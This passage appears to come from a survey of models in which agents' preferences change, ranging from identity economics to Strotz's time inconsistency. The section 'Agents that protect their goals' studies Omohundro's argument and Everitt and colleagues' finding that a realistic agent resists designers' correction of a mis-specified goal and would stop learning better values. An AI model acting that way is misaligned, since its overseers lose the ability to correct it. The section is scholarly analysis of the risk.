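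But Chavalarias still chose the four rules, and that choice affects the results. An earlier version of the model, in *Meta-mimetism in Spatial Games* (Chavalarias and Bourgine, 2003), had no payoff minimisers and instead included a rule of copying neighbours at random. In its main example, about 70 per cent of the agents became conformists and 20 per cent became maximisers, while random copying died out. The earlier version also used different payoffs and let agents play against themselves, so the list of rules isn't the only reason the shares differed. But leaving out minimisers ruled out the later result, in which they made up a fifth of the population and provided nearly half of its cooperation.

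Chavalarias replies that modellers should work out what agents can perceive and compute, then include every rule that follows, rather than draw up such lists by hand. Agents that can see payoffs, count behaviours, and find the highest and lowest of several numbers will have exactly the four rules of the 2007 simulation. Following the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, he adds that anyone who can imagine a rule can also imagine its opposite. If a rule then turns out to be rare, it is because the other agents drove it out, rather than because the modeller left it out.

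The reply makes the choice less arbitrary, but the modeller still has to decide what the agents perceive. If agents could also see how many imitators each neighbour has, they could copy the most imitated one, and prestige would become a possible aim. It also isn't obvious that people who can imagine trying to be poor are as likely to start with that aim as with the aim of being rich, which equal starting shares require.

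The principle of copying whoever is better placed is also fixed. Agents can change how they rank their neighbours, but they can't decide to stop comparing themselves with others, or keep a rule out of loyalty when someone else does better by it. Chavalarias's claim that the set of rules alone determines how the population changes is true only once the modeller has written the copying procedure into the rules, including details such as that an agent keeps its rule if a better-placed neighbour shares it.

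He proves that every game of this kind has a fixed table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. This table serves as the updating rule F from the beginning of this report. So the agents' criteria are endogenous, but the rule for changing them is fixed. Any model that can run on a computer probably has the same limitation.

The agents also see their neighbours' rules without error, so Chavalarias calls them mind-readers. He concedes that this is unrealistic and suggests treating people's misjudgements as random mistakes. That may not be enough, because a cooperating minimiser and a conformist in a cooperative area behave identically, and an agent that could see only behaviour would confuse them systematically. Chavalarias notes that an outside observer could often infer which agent follows which rule from the pattern on the whole grid, but the agents can see only eight neighbours.

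New criteria cannot appear in the simulations. Chavalarias asks whether a population of conformists and anti-conformists could ever invent money, and with it the aim of getting rich. He answers that no program can fully do this, because any rule an agent might adopt must already be expressible in the program's language. At best, a modeller can start with a few of the possible rules and let random changes introduce others. Chavalarias leaves open how much such a model misses.

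He calls the 2006 paper only a first outline and says it lacks learning, perception and foresight, among other things. The grid simulation implies trends that experimenters could look for in people, such as a weaker influence of initial cooperation when the dilemma is stronger. He expects that experiments would probably refute these trends because the model is so simple.

### A proposal that includes rivalry

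Girard's mediator was also a rival, but Chavalarias's agents have no particular wish to beat the neighbours they copy. Antunes and colleagues propose adding rivalry. They start from belief-desire-intention, a common design for artificial agents in which the designer usually supplies the desires, and would have agents get new goals from their neighbours through imitation, envy and competition.

Each agent would hold several policies (ways of behaving) and use one of them to pursue its current goal. A higher-level policy would decide when to adopt the goals and policies of a neighbour, called the mediator. An imitating agent would try to become like its mediator, while a competing agent would try to outdo the mediator at the same task. The policies are small programs that evolve through genetic programming, which varies them and keeps the versions that do well.

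Antunes and colleagues report only a preliminary exploration, without figures. They put agents in settings where the conditions for success kept changing and found that a policy that did very well in one situation could fail in another. They were still investigating whether imitation and competition would help with this, so their work provides no evidence that borrowed desires improve an agent's performance or produce the rivalries Girard described.

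The design also keeps a fixed standard that Chavalarias tried to do without. Antunes and colleagues say that their agents should acquire goals through envy and imitation rather than fitness. But they evaluate the agents' behaviour by independent measures, and the agents cannot see the reward functions used in the exploration, so an agent could adopt its neighbour's goal, achieve it and still count as a failure.

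## Models in which identity shapes what an agent wants

People sometimes explain what they want by saying who they are. A doctor might stay late because she thinks a good doctor would, and she might want other things if she stopped thinking of herself as a doctor. In Chavalarias's simulations, the closest thing to an identity is the rule an agent settles on among its neighbours. Other modellers represent identity more directly but disagree about what it is and how much of it can change.

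Economists have mostly left the study of identity to sociologists. In *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*, Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024) attribute this partly to economists' habit of treating preferences as given and stable, whereas forming an identity usually changes a person's preferences.

### Valuing the fit between conduct and category

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, add a person's self-image, I, to her utility function:

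U = U(own actions, others' actions, I)

I = I(own actions, others' actions; c, ε, P)

Here c stands for the social categories in which she places herself and everyone else, ε for her given characteristics, and P for the prescriptions, which describe how people in each category should behave and what they should ideally be like. Her self-image improves if her category has high status, if she resembles its ideal, and if she and others behave as prescribed.

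In Akerlof and Kranton's model, people value following the prescriptions for their social category as an end in itself. Graduates, for example, give money to their own university even if another charity could do more good with it. Akerlof and Kranton avoid the word "norm" because economists often assume that people obey norms only to escape punishment. In their model, someone who violates a prescription feels uncomfortable even if nobody punishes her.

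Here is their main example, with a story and numbers added. Everyone in a village believes that villagers should fish and shouldn't paint. Tom likes fishing and Greta likes painting. Each gets a payoff of 10 from the activity they like and nothing from the other. If Greta paints, she loses 4 because she feels less of a villager, and Tom loses 5 because her painting unsettles his sense of what a villager is. He can get his 5 back by mocking her, but this lowers his payoff by 2 and hers by 8.

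Greta foresees that painting would leave her with 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, so she fishes and gets 0. If the burden of mocking her were greater than 5 for Tom, he would put up with her painting. If painting were worth more than 12 to her, she would paint and endure the mockery. If her own discomfort were greater than 10, she would give up painting even if Tom said nothing.

A fine of more than 3 would stop Tom from mocking Greta. She would then paint and get a utility of 6, while Tom's utility would fall from 10 to 5. If one is willing to add their utilities, the total would rise from 10 to 11. Nobody can protect Tom from Greta's painting and also protect her from his response.

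Greta's taste for painting stays the same throughout. Her standard of evaluation would change if a campaign persuaded the villagers that painting was disgraceful and raised her discomfort from 4 to 12. This is the social channel, but the simplest version of the model takes c, ε and P as given, so the campaign comes from outside it. Akerlof and Kranton add that people can choose their categories to some extent, and that advertisers, law schools and political leaders try to change prescriptions. They say the choice of identity may be the most important "economic" decision people make.

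Their evidence that people care about others' conduct includes a telephone survey of 70 households. Respondents heard about a male carpenter who baits and teases the first woman carpenter at his company. When asked about possible reasons, 84 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine when a woman did the same job, and 80 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he was afraid his male colleagues would tease him if he didn't join in. The second motive is ordinary fear of punishment, which the survey doesn't separate from a threatened self-image. The survey also measures what people believe about the carpenter's motives, and they may be wrong about why such men behave this way.

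Later models give the choice of category a larger role. In *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network* (2024), people of equal ability can choose different identities, and therefore different actions, if their network is cohesive in a particular sense. In *Social identity and social free riding* (Bernard, Hett and Mechtel, 2016), people can join a group for the status it gives them. Those who would contribute little to the group's status also want to join, and if they do, they lower that status and change the group's stereotype.

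### Groups that change the people who join them

Horst, Kirman and Teschl (2006), in *Changing Identity*, object to putting identity into a utility function at all, because one can then no longer tell what a person wants from what society has taught her to want. For example, Greta's discomfort at painting counts as hers in the same way as her love of painting does. They also object that the person has no say in what society teaches her to want, although people can reflect on their social position and try to leave it.

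They therefore treat social identity as one part of a personal identity, which includes who someone wants to become. Suppose Nadia sings for fun but would like to be a more serious musician, so she joins a choir that seems to suit her. Rehearsals make her more ambitious, and by summer the choir no longer seems serious enough. Meanwhile, other casual singers have joined for the same reason, making the choir more relaxed. She starts looking for a stricter one.

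In the model, people choose between groups with probabilities that depend on their own characteristics and those of the groups. People change when they join a group, and they also change the group. This is circular, because Nadia's preferences determine which choir she joins, and that choir determines her preferences. Horst and colleagues handle the circularity by having the two changes alternate over time.

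Groups can become stable while their members keep moving between them. If two choirs of 60 and 30 singers each send six singers to the other every month, and the newcomers resemble those they replace, both choirs keep their size and character, though hardly any singer stays for good. Similarly, on Chavalarias's grid, the shares of the four rules stopped changing while some agents were still changing.

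The main condition is that a small change in a person shifts her choice probabilities only slightly. If singers like Nadia changed choirs whenever their ambitions grew a little, the choirs might never settle. Horst and colleagues find an equilibrium only if personal identity matters little. They take this to suggest, paradoxically, that people can have well-established identities only in a society that keeps changing. That seems to go beyond the result, because failing to find an equilibrium doesn't prove that none exists, and a society that keeps changing might also leave people without settled identities.

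The model has no common standard for comparing the people Nadia might become. Horst and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to say whether she has chosen well, since the identity she chose also governs her preferences.

### Learning which utility function to adopt

In *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues model a person who adopts a "persona", a utility function to act on. She judges personas by their material payoff and learns over a long timescale which one serves her best. Over a short timescale, she tries to satisfy the persona she has, even when another action would earn her more. The model resembles Güth and Yaari's indirect evolutionary approach, but it replaces natural selection over generations with learning within one person's lifetime.

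Ann and Bob can illustrate this with a new prisoner's dilemma, which they play only once. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Ann adopts a persona that adds half of Bob's payoff to her own:

| Ann's utility | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 | 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 |
| Ann defects | 6 + ½ × 0 = 6 | 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 |

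She now wants to cooperate if Bob does and to defect if he doesn't. If she can see that Bob is selfish, she expects him to defect, so she defects too and gets 3, the same as she would get without concern for him. If Bob has adopted the same persona, they can both cooperate and get 5 each. Concern for Bob then raises Ann's material payoff by 2. But each must expect the other to cooperate, because two concerned players who expect defection will both defect.

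If Bob moves first, Ann's concern benefits her even when he is selfish. He knows she will do whatever he does, so he gets 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, and he cooperates. If Ann were selfish, she would defect whatever he did, so he would defect too.

Before he acts, Bob must be able to observe, or at least reliably infer, how much weight Ann gives to his payoff, just as the neighbour had to recognise a vengeful farmer. When they move at the same time, she needs to know the same about him. A promise to cooperate isn't enough, since a selfish person can also make one. Ann's persona must also be hard to drop, because if she could give up her concern for his payoff just after he cooperated, she would defect.

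Wolpert and colleagues predict that introducing an incentive to cooperate can make players stop cooperating. Something similar can happen to Ann and Bob if an official compensates anyone who cooperates with a defector, so that the victim gets 2 instead of nothing. A concerned Ann will now cooperate even if Bob defects, because that gives her 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 in utility and defecting gives her 4.5. Bob can therefore be selfish, defect and earn 6, which leaves her with a material payoff of 2. Since concern no longer improves a player's own material payoff, both learn to be selfish and end up with 3 each instead of 5. A different weight on Bob's payoff wouldn't help, because Ann would cooperate whatever Bob did if the weight were above one third and defect whatever he did if it were below.

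Wolpert and colleagues also apply their model to the traveller's dilemma. Two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage, and both receive the lower claim, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Selfish players should undercut each other until both claim the minimum, but people in experiments often claim far more. Wolpert and colleagues report that personas can explain these high claims.

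While she is playing, Ann really does want Bob to do well. But she keeps that want only because it benefits her, so the ultimate standard in the persona model is as fixed as it is in the fitness-based models.

### Preferences as completed patterns

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) do without an ultimate standard of this kind in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Their actors receive observations from the environment but no rewards. They model each person as having something like a large language model in the brain, a network p that has learned from the surrounding culture and predicts how a sequence of words will continue. When Alice's own network predicts what she will do next, that prediction is her decision.

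An actor first takes in an observation and retrieves related memories. It then uses the network to answer some questions, of which the most important are what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The answer to the last question is its action. In symbols, the actor draws its action from

p(action | observation, retrieved memories, earlier answers)

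and afterwards stores a record of the whole episode as a new memory.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana, and recalls that she is hungry and likes apples. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A remembered rule against eating apples would have the same effect, but it would also apply in many other situations. She doesn't need a memory to keep her from eating the plate, because her network already contains that common sense.

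Leibo and colleagues define preferences by these probabilities. In a given context, Alice prefers x to y if she is more likely to choose x when offered both. Her preferences therefore result from the process. They can change through the outcome channel, for instance if someone who remembers many happy hours of Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it. She then listens to more of it, which gives her more such memories. Pepper similarly learned to prefer what it had often met, but in Alice's case one remembered sentence can influence her preferences more than a hundred meals.

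Leibo and colleagues think the social channel matters far more. In their model, other people's approval and disapproval are further information that changes the likely continuation, not rewards or punishments. For example, if someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears of it.

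Information that an actor often recalls can gradually become part of the network itself. Someone whose friends all eat vegetables may at first have to remind herself that she is a vegetarian. Later she no longer needs the reminder, and hearing that meat is on sale makes no difference to her.

| | What identity is | What changes it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Kranton | A self-image based on social categories | Own and others' conduct, and sometimes a choice of category | Categories and prescriptions, in the simplest version |
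| Horst and colleagues | Personal characteristics, including group membership | Joining groups that themselves change | How people choose groups, and how people and groups affect each other |
| Wolpert and colleagues | The utility function a person plays by | Learning which one pays | The material payoffs that guide the learning |
| Leibo and colleagues | An answer to "what kind of person am I?" | New memories and, more slowly, changes in the network | The procedure for completing patterns, and often the network |

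### The case against a fixed utility function

Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives and that reward-based theories can be made to fit all the facts, but they argue that such theories are needlessly complicated. The modeller has to supply a utility function from outside, and small changes in its numbers can change the results dramatically, as they did for Ann and Bob when one payoff rose from 0 to 2.

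They also argue that fixed utility functions reverse cause and effect. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than the reverse. And they doubt that a person's standards share a common scale. Someone may belong to both a religious group that forbids alcohol and a whisky club. All whiskies are equally bad by the group's standard, while the smoky ones are best by the club's, and people follow different standards in different settings.

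In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to rational choice itself. They argue that people learn to list their options, work out the consequences and pick the best because some communities expect it. A manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble with her superiors. Other skilled people work differently. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt successfully with bows they make themselves, yet in a study by Harris and colleagues, expert bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in a bow's design. Most participants justified their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way".

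The bow makers are good evidence that people can do well without calculating consequences. They are weaker evidence against utility, because a bow maker may still want a bow that kills game and trust traditional methods to produce one.

The argument about cause and effect works against utility functions that never change, but not against Pollak's model of coffee drinkers or Bisin and Verdier's model of families, where preferences change within the model. Leibo and colleagues know of such repairs and compare them to epicycles, the extra circles that Ptolemy's astronomy needed to fit the planets' motions. But it is hard to say which theory is simpler. Their theory removes the utility function but adds a network trained on an enormous amount of text. They reply that a reward-based theory would need a similar network for common sense. That is fair if the aim is to model everyday life in full,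 but Pollak's model needs only a few numbers to describe a coffee habit.

### A hidden objective

Alice doesn't eat the apple to make her own behaviour easier to predict. A critic might suspect that the network contains a fixed objective, partly because its training rewards accurate prediction, but that reward explains how the network came about and isn't something Alice wants.

A better reason for suspicion is an assumption in the 2024 paper, that the network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". Leibo and colleagues also say that the network induces a hidden preference ordering over possible behaviours. Anyone can turn its probabilities into a utility function:

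u(x, context) = log p(x | context)

If Alice chooses the apple nine times out of ten, its utility is about 2.2 higher than the banana's. If Bob's request reduces this to two times in ten, the apple's utility is about 1.4 lower than the banana's. The function u doesn't change as long as the network stays the same. The same rewriting turned any changing utility into a fixed function V of outcomes and histories, and it is just as uninformative here.

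The theory doesn't require an agent to have a fixed ranking that depends only on outcomes, which would be a real hidden objective. Leibo and colleagues describe someone who prefers a beach holiday to the mountains when she thinks of her health, the mountains to a foreign city when she feels adventurous, and the city to the beach when she feels intellectual. No single ranking of the three holidays fits these choices.

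Experiments could test whether a particular network pursues some goal in every context by giving it different identities and memories and checking whether it keeps making the same trade-offs. Measuring its preferences takes care, because Leibo and colleagues expect that both people and language models would usually give different answers when choosing between pairs of items than when ranking the whole list.

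### Fitting any behaviour

The theory's flexibility is a more serious problem. To show that it can explain whatever utility theory explains, Leibo and colleagues imagine giving the network a description of a game and the goal of maximizing some quantity r. A powerful enough network will then choose the action that maximizes r. If it doesn't, they can say that the network wasn't powerful enough or that its reasoning went wrong, so neither outcome counts against the theory. A modeller can also choose the memories, so the theory could even explain Alice eating the plate if she remembered that this one was edible. It can explain original behaviour too, because the network can combine several influences into something that none of them suggested.

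The theory makes risky predictions only if the modeller fixes the network, the questions and the memories in advance. Leibo and colleagues do offer some predictions that could fail. Erasing a memory should change an actor's behaviour before the memory has become part of the network, but not afterwards. In the 2026 paper, they distinguish norms that people can state as rules from norms they have absorbed but can't put into words. Distraction should interfere with the first kind but leave the second largely intact, and arguments should hardly affect the second. They also conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms.

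Even if newcomers followed a group's norms, they might not have come to value what the norms require. Ross and colleagues discuss cases, described by the economist Timur Kuran, in which people keep following a norm that nobody likes any more, because they fear shame or the secret police. If preferences are whatever an actor is most likely to choose, these people prefer to obey. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the same people would choose differently in private, which is a different context. To find out whether a group had changed its members' values and not just their conduct, an experimenter would therefore have to observe them when the group wasn't watching.

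## Value stability when the standard can change

Suppose an experimenter found that a choir had changed what Nadia wants from music, and that the change persisted when the other singers weren't around. It still wouldn't be clear whether her values were unstable, because "stable values" can mean several things, including a utility function that never changes and one that has changed and then settled. An agent can be stable in one sense but not another.

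### Five meanings of stability

In the strictest sense, values are stable if the utility function always assigns each outcome the same number. Houlding's shopper, who had never eaten a banana, had stable values in this sense because her tastes stayed the same even as she learned what she liked and changed what she bought.

A standard of evaluation can also be at a resting point, where the updating rule leaves it as it is. Pollak's coffee drinker reached one at 6.67 coffees a week. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, gives a general rule for tastes that follow consumption. With a single good, a simple version is

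dq/dt = x − αq

In this model, the strength of someone's taste for a good, q, changes at the rate x − αq, where x is how much of it she consumes. If α is ½ and she eats 3 curries a week, her taste for curry moves towards 6, where it stops changing because 3 − ½ × 6 = 0. Her utility function changes as her taste does, so she reaches a stable state without having had a fixed standard.

After a disturbance, a preference may or may not return to its resting point. If the curry eater spends a year abroad on bland food, her taste for curry fades, but it climbs back to 6 once she is home and eating 3 curries a week again. An agent with no updating rule also keeps the same utility function as long as nothing interferes with it, but if a head injury makes it dislike music, nothing brings the liking back.

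The curry eater recovers only if she returns to her old diet, which an agent that chooses its own experiences may not do. The agent with desire weights went back to its original favourite if it could choose before its ranking had reversed, but moved further from it if it could choose only afterwards. It can therefore recover from a small disturbance but not a large one.

A population can keep a steady mix of standards while its members change, as with the two choirs that exchanged six singers a month. The mix can also shift without any member changing, as when revenge spread among the farmers. Chavalarias's counterfactual stability requires that no individual would rather be in a neighbour's place, and a steady mix doesn't guarantee that.

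Finally, some people care less about whether their values change than about whether they approve of the change. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* considers a person whose preferences change with experience and who may or may not identify with the new ones. Her approval depends on her preferences about her own preferences, which philosophers often call second-order desires. The violinist who sets out to love chamber music approves of the change in her preferences. A smoker who has craved cigarettes for twenty years and wishes he didn't has a stable preference that he does not endorse.

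Approval can change too. Someone may dread becoming the kind of person who enjoys office politics, then become one and be glad of it. Calling such a change "endorsed" requires deciding whether her earlier or later opinion counts.

### Planning for a self with other wishes

An agent that expects its preferences to change has to decide what to do about its later wishes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studies an ordinary case in which only the date changes. People often give extra weight to pleasures that are near in time. As time passes, different pleasures become near, so a plan that looked best last week may no longer look best today.

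Suppose someone has a cheese ripening in the fridge. Eating it is worth 6 on Monday, 10 on Tuesday and 16 on Wednesday. The owner gives full weight to the present day and half weight to every later day.

| | Eating it on Monday | On Tuesday | On Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value as she sees it on Monday | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Value as she sees it on Tuesday | no longer possible | 10 | 8 |

On Monday she plans to wait until Wednesday. On Tuesday she would rather eat the cheese at once, although it has ripened exactly as she expected. If she is naive, she doesn't foresee this change, so she waits on Monday and eats the cheese on Tuesday, the option she liked least on Monday. Strotz calls people who keep breaking their plans this way spendthrifts.

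A sophisticated planner knows what she will do on Tuesday. She can precommit, for example by asking a neighbour to keep the cheese until Wednesday. On Monday this is worth up to 2 to her, because she values waiting until Wednesday at 8 and eating the cheese that day at 6. If she has no such neighbour, she can follow what Strotz calls consistent planning and pick the best plan that she will actually carry out. She won't carry out a plan to wait until Wednesday, so she compares 6 for Monday with 5 for Tuesday. Without a way to commit, her foresight therefore leads her to eat the cheese earlier, on Monday, even though she most wanted to wait.

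Strotz shows that people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Suppose an owner can gain 6 by acting on Monday, 10 on Tuesday or 16 on Wednesday, and each day's delay takes a fifth off the value. On Monday the owner would plan to wait until Wednesday, because waiting is worth 10.2, compared with 8 for Tuesday and 6 for Monday. On Tuesday the owner would still want to wait, because Wednesday is then worth 12.8, compared with 10 for acting that day.

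In Strotz's account, the owner is a different person on Tuesday, with her old discount function shifted forward by a day. Her standard is unchanged if we describe it as the rule "full weight for today, half for later", but it has changed if we describe it as her ranking of Tuesday's cheese and Wednesday's cheese, which reverses overnight.

Strotz supposes that most people are born overvaluing rewards that are close in time, and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount the future at a constant rate. He thinks this training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to act as if their tastes had changed, and occasionally lapse into a binge. Two adults could therefore be equally thrifty even though one acquired a new standard from their upbringing and the other learned to manage the old one. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a later paper, also distinguishes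 steady conduct from steady tastes, and calls a plan effectively consistent when a person with changing tastes does not revise it over time.

He also argues that people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. This reason is stronger for a career or a marriage than for a cheese, because the later self may know things that the earlier one didn't.

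### Choosing what to value

Strotz's planner takes her later wishes as given and works around them. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) instead let people choose a worldview that shapes how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives her present worldview relative to the one she expects to have.

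If α is her present worldview and α′ the one she is considering, she chooses α′ to maximise

(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

Here z(α′) is what she would do with the new worldview, and λ is the weight on her present worldview. A more flexible mindset has a smaller λ.

Ruth lives in a city and could move to a remote island. By her present standard, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 2. Moving would give her an islander's standard, by which living in the city is worth 1 and living on the island is worth 8. If λ is the weight on her present standard, moving scores (1 − λ) × 8 + λ × 2 = 8 − 6λ. Staying leaves her standard unchanged and scores 5 whatever λ is, so she moves if λ is below one half. For example, moving scores 6.2 when λ is 0.3 and 3.8 when λ is 0.7.

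These sums treat a point on the islander's scale as equal to a point on the city dweller's. If the islander's scores were 0.5 and 4 instead of 1 and 8, an islander would make the same choices, but the move would score 4 − 2λ and Ruth would stay however flexible she was. As in the canteen, we can't tell how the two scales compare from the choices made under each standard.

In an appendix, Bernheim and colleagues analyse a case with two possible actions and worldviews ranging from 0 to 1. The best worldview to adopt is always one of the two extremes, and which one depends on whether the person starts above or below a threshold. Two people with almost identical moderate views can therefore end up at opposite extremes.

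Unlike in the persona model of Wolpert and colleagues, a person in this model has no material payoff by which to choose between worldviews. When λ is 0, nothing stops her from adopting whichever worldview makes her life look best once she holds it.

### Agents that protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would try to keep their goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future self wants it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and find that it holds for only one kind of agent.

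At each step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and also the utility function it will have at the next step. It can always keep the one it has. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing the future:

- a hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step;
- an ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own behaviour as if modifying itself made no difference;
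- a realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self would behave.

Their example is a chess program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its moves are legal and who wins. Because of a bug, it can type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, so a steady utility of 1 is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that the program earns an average of 0.5 per step if it plays seriously and 0.1 if it stops caring about chess.

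| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic program types the command, since nothing can score higher than 10. The ignorant program is indifferent and may type it by accident. Only the realistic program refuses, because it foresees that its future self would play badly. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, however it modifies itself. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster.

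A hedonistic Ruth would compare 8 with 5 and move to the island, while a realistic Ruth would compare 2 with 5 and stay. Bernheim and colleagues' formula gives these choices when λ is 0 and 1, respectively. An ignorant Ruth might rent a cottage on the island for the summer, expecting to want to come home.

Everitt and colleagues point out that protecting a goal isn't always desirable. If designers make a mistake in specifying an agent's goal, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they build it to learn better values over time, it will want to stop learning, because the later values are worse by its present utility function. The same agent may also give up exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually sacrifices some utility.

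### Changes that goal protection misses

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and they say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. Most of the changes in the earlier models happen to agents who don't know or don't care that they are changing. Ruth, for example, could be realistic about everything she foresees and still end up on the island because of changes she didn't foresee.

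Suppose Ruth starts spending weekends on the island for the sailing, and each weekend moves her standard a twentieth of the way from the city dweller's to the islander's. After n weekends, staying is worth 5 − 0.2n to her and moving is worth 2 + 0.3n. The two are equal after six weekends, and after seven she prefers to move, by 4.1 to 3.6. If she had known where the weekends would lead, she could have weighed them against the loss of her original standard. But she compares each one only with a weekend in the city. From the seventh weekend on, a realistic Ruth would refuse any offer to restore her old standard, because she protects whatever standard she has at the time.

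An agent in the model can also decline any change by choosing its current utility function again. Pollak's coffee drinker can keep her habit from growing only by drinking less coffee, which means giving up something she wants now. Children who grow up thrifty didn't choose thrift, and Everitt and colleagues leave out changes that others make to the agent.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent's surroundings respond to what it does and not to how it has modified itself. This rules out cases where other people can see what someone wants. When Ann adopted a persona that cared about Bob, he cooperated, and her material payoff was 5 instead of 3. An Ann who cared only about her own material payoff and judged the future realistically would therefore want to change her utility function. The argument is weakest for agents whose goals are visible to others, because giving up a goal can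 then be a good way to achieve it.

What counts as modifying a goal also matters. Everitt and colleagues note that an ordinary learning program doesn't modify its policy in their sense, even though it acts differently as it learns, because a single fixed rule determines its action after every history. Their utility functions also take histories as inputs. If the coffee drinker's utility function already includes how her past consumption affects her enjoyment, then forming a habit leaves that function unchanged, and she doesn't need to avoid the habit to protect her goal.

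### A series of improvements

Economists usually judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they call consumer sovereignty. Strotz thinks this principle loses its meaning when preferences change, because a person over time is like "an infinity of individuals". He compares the person to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next oldest takes over. Asking what the family wants doesn't help if each head of the family gives the brothers' interests different weights.

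In practice, he would trust people to divide their resources between future dates, as long as none of the dates is close. This works in the cheese example because on the previous Friday the owner could compare Tuesday and Wednesday without being tempted by either. It doesn't help Ruth, because at every date she has one standard, the other, or a mixture of the two.

Von Weizsäcker is more hopeful. He proposes judging a change by whether someone could reach it through a series of steps, each an improvement according to her preferences at the time. The proposal fails if such a series can lead in a circle, as it did in the canteen. He shows that, under certain conditions, this cannot happen if preferences are adaptive, meaning that anyone who prefers y to x when used to x also prefers y to x once she is used to y. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* gives the example of a Berliner who would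 rather live in Paris and prefers it even more after moving there.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences like the canteen agent's anti-adaptive, because getting used to something makes it less attractive. An agent that values change for its own sake can keep switching to options it prefers at the time and repeatedly end up back where it started.

The short proof in *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* also assumes that utility can be compared across tastes and that a basket of goods is worth most to a person who is used to it. Suppose a person is used to a basket worth 4 to her. Switching to a better one raises her utility to 5, and getting used to it can't lower her utility and may raise it, perhaps to 6. The next switch raises it to 7, and so on. Her utility never falls, so she can't return to the first basket, which is worth at most 4 to her whatever her tastes become.

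The general theorem does without such comparisons, but it assumes that goods come in continuous amounts, that people always want more of them and that preferences vary in a regular way. Without these conditions the result can fail. Take three towns, with these rankings:

| Someone used to | Ranks the towns |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive for every pair of towns, yet a resident of A would move to B, then to C, then back to A, and each move would be an improvement. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, however, von Weizsäcker (2014) states that, under his conditions, series of improvements are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

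When there are no circles, one fixed ranking shows which baskets a person can reach from which others. For the coffee drinker, that ranking is the fixed utility function coffee × coffee × fruit, which fitted her settled purchases but described nobody's preferences.

She starts with 6 coffees and 3.5 pieces of fruit and has a habit level of 3. She would refuse 4 coffees and 9 pieces of fruit, since 1 × 9 = 9 is less than 3 × 3.5 = 10.5, but she would accept 5 coffees and 5.3 pieces of fruit, which score 2 × 5.3 = 10.6. After that switch, her habit level falls to 2.5, and she accepts the 4 coffees and 9 pieces of fruit because 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 is more than 2.5 × 5.3 = 13.25. By the fixed ranking, the three baskets score 126, 132.5 and 144 in the order she holds them. Algebra shows that every step she regards as an improvement raises this score, so no series of improvements leads her back to a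 basket she has given up.

The result gives a definite answer when her initial and final preferences disagree. Whether that answer is right depends on von Weizsäcker's improvement axiom, under which people prefer a series of improvements to standing still, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way, provided they expect not to be led in a circle. He considers this a weak assumption. But the coffee drinker initially ranked the final basket below the one she had. If she judged the future realistically by her present standard, she would foresee where the two steps led and refuse to take both. The axiom in effect rules out goal protection, and a salesman could exploit anyone who followed it by offering the steps one at a time.

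The same method may also apply when social influence changes preferences. In a later book, von Weizsäcker treats imitation of other people as a case of adaptive preferences.

### People who have learned to want little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued that satisfied desires are poor evidence of how well off people are. Someone who lives with lasting poverty or discrimination may come to want little, since wanting more would only make her unhappy, and may then report being content. Elster's fox similarly stops wanting the grapes it can't reach, but Sen is concerned with people whose whole range of options is narrow.

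Von Weizsäcker's theory provides a partial answer. Nobody reaches poverty through a series of improvements, so getting used to a loss doesn't turn it into a gain. Because he assumes that people always want more goods, a contented poor person would still accept a larger basket of goods, and the theory ranks the larger basket higher.

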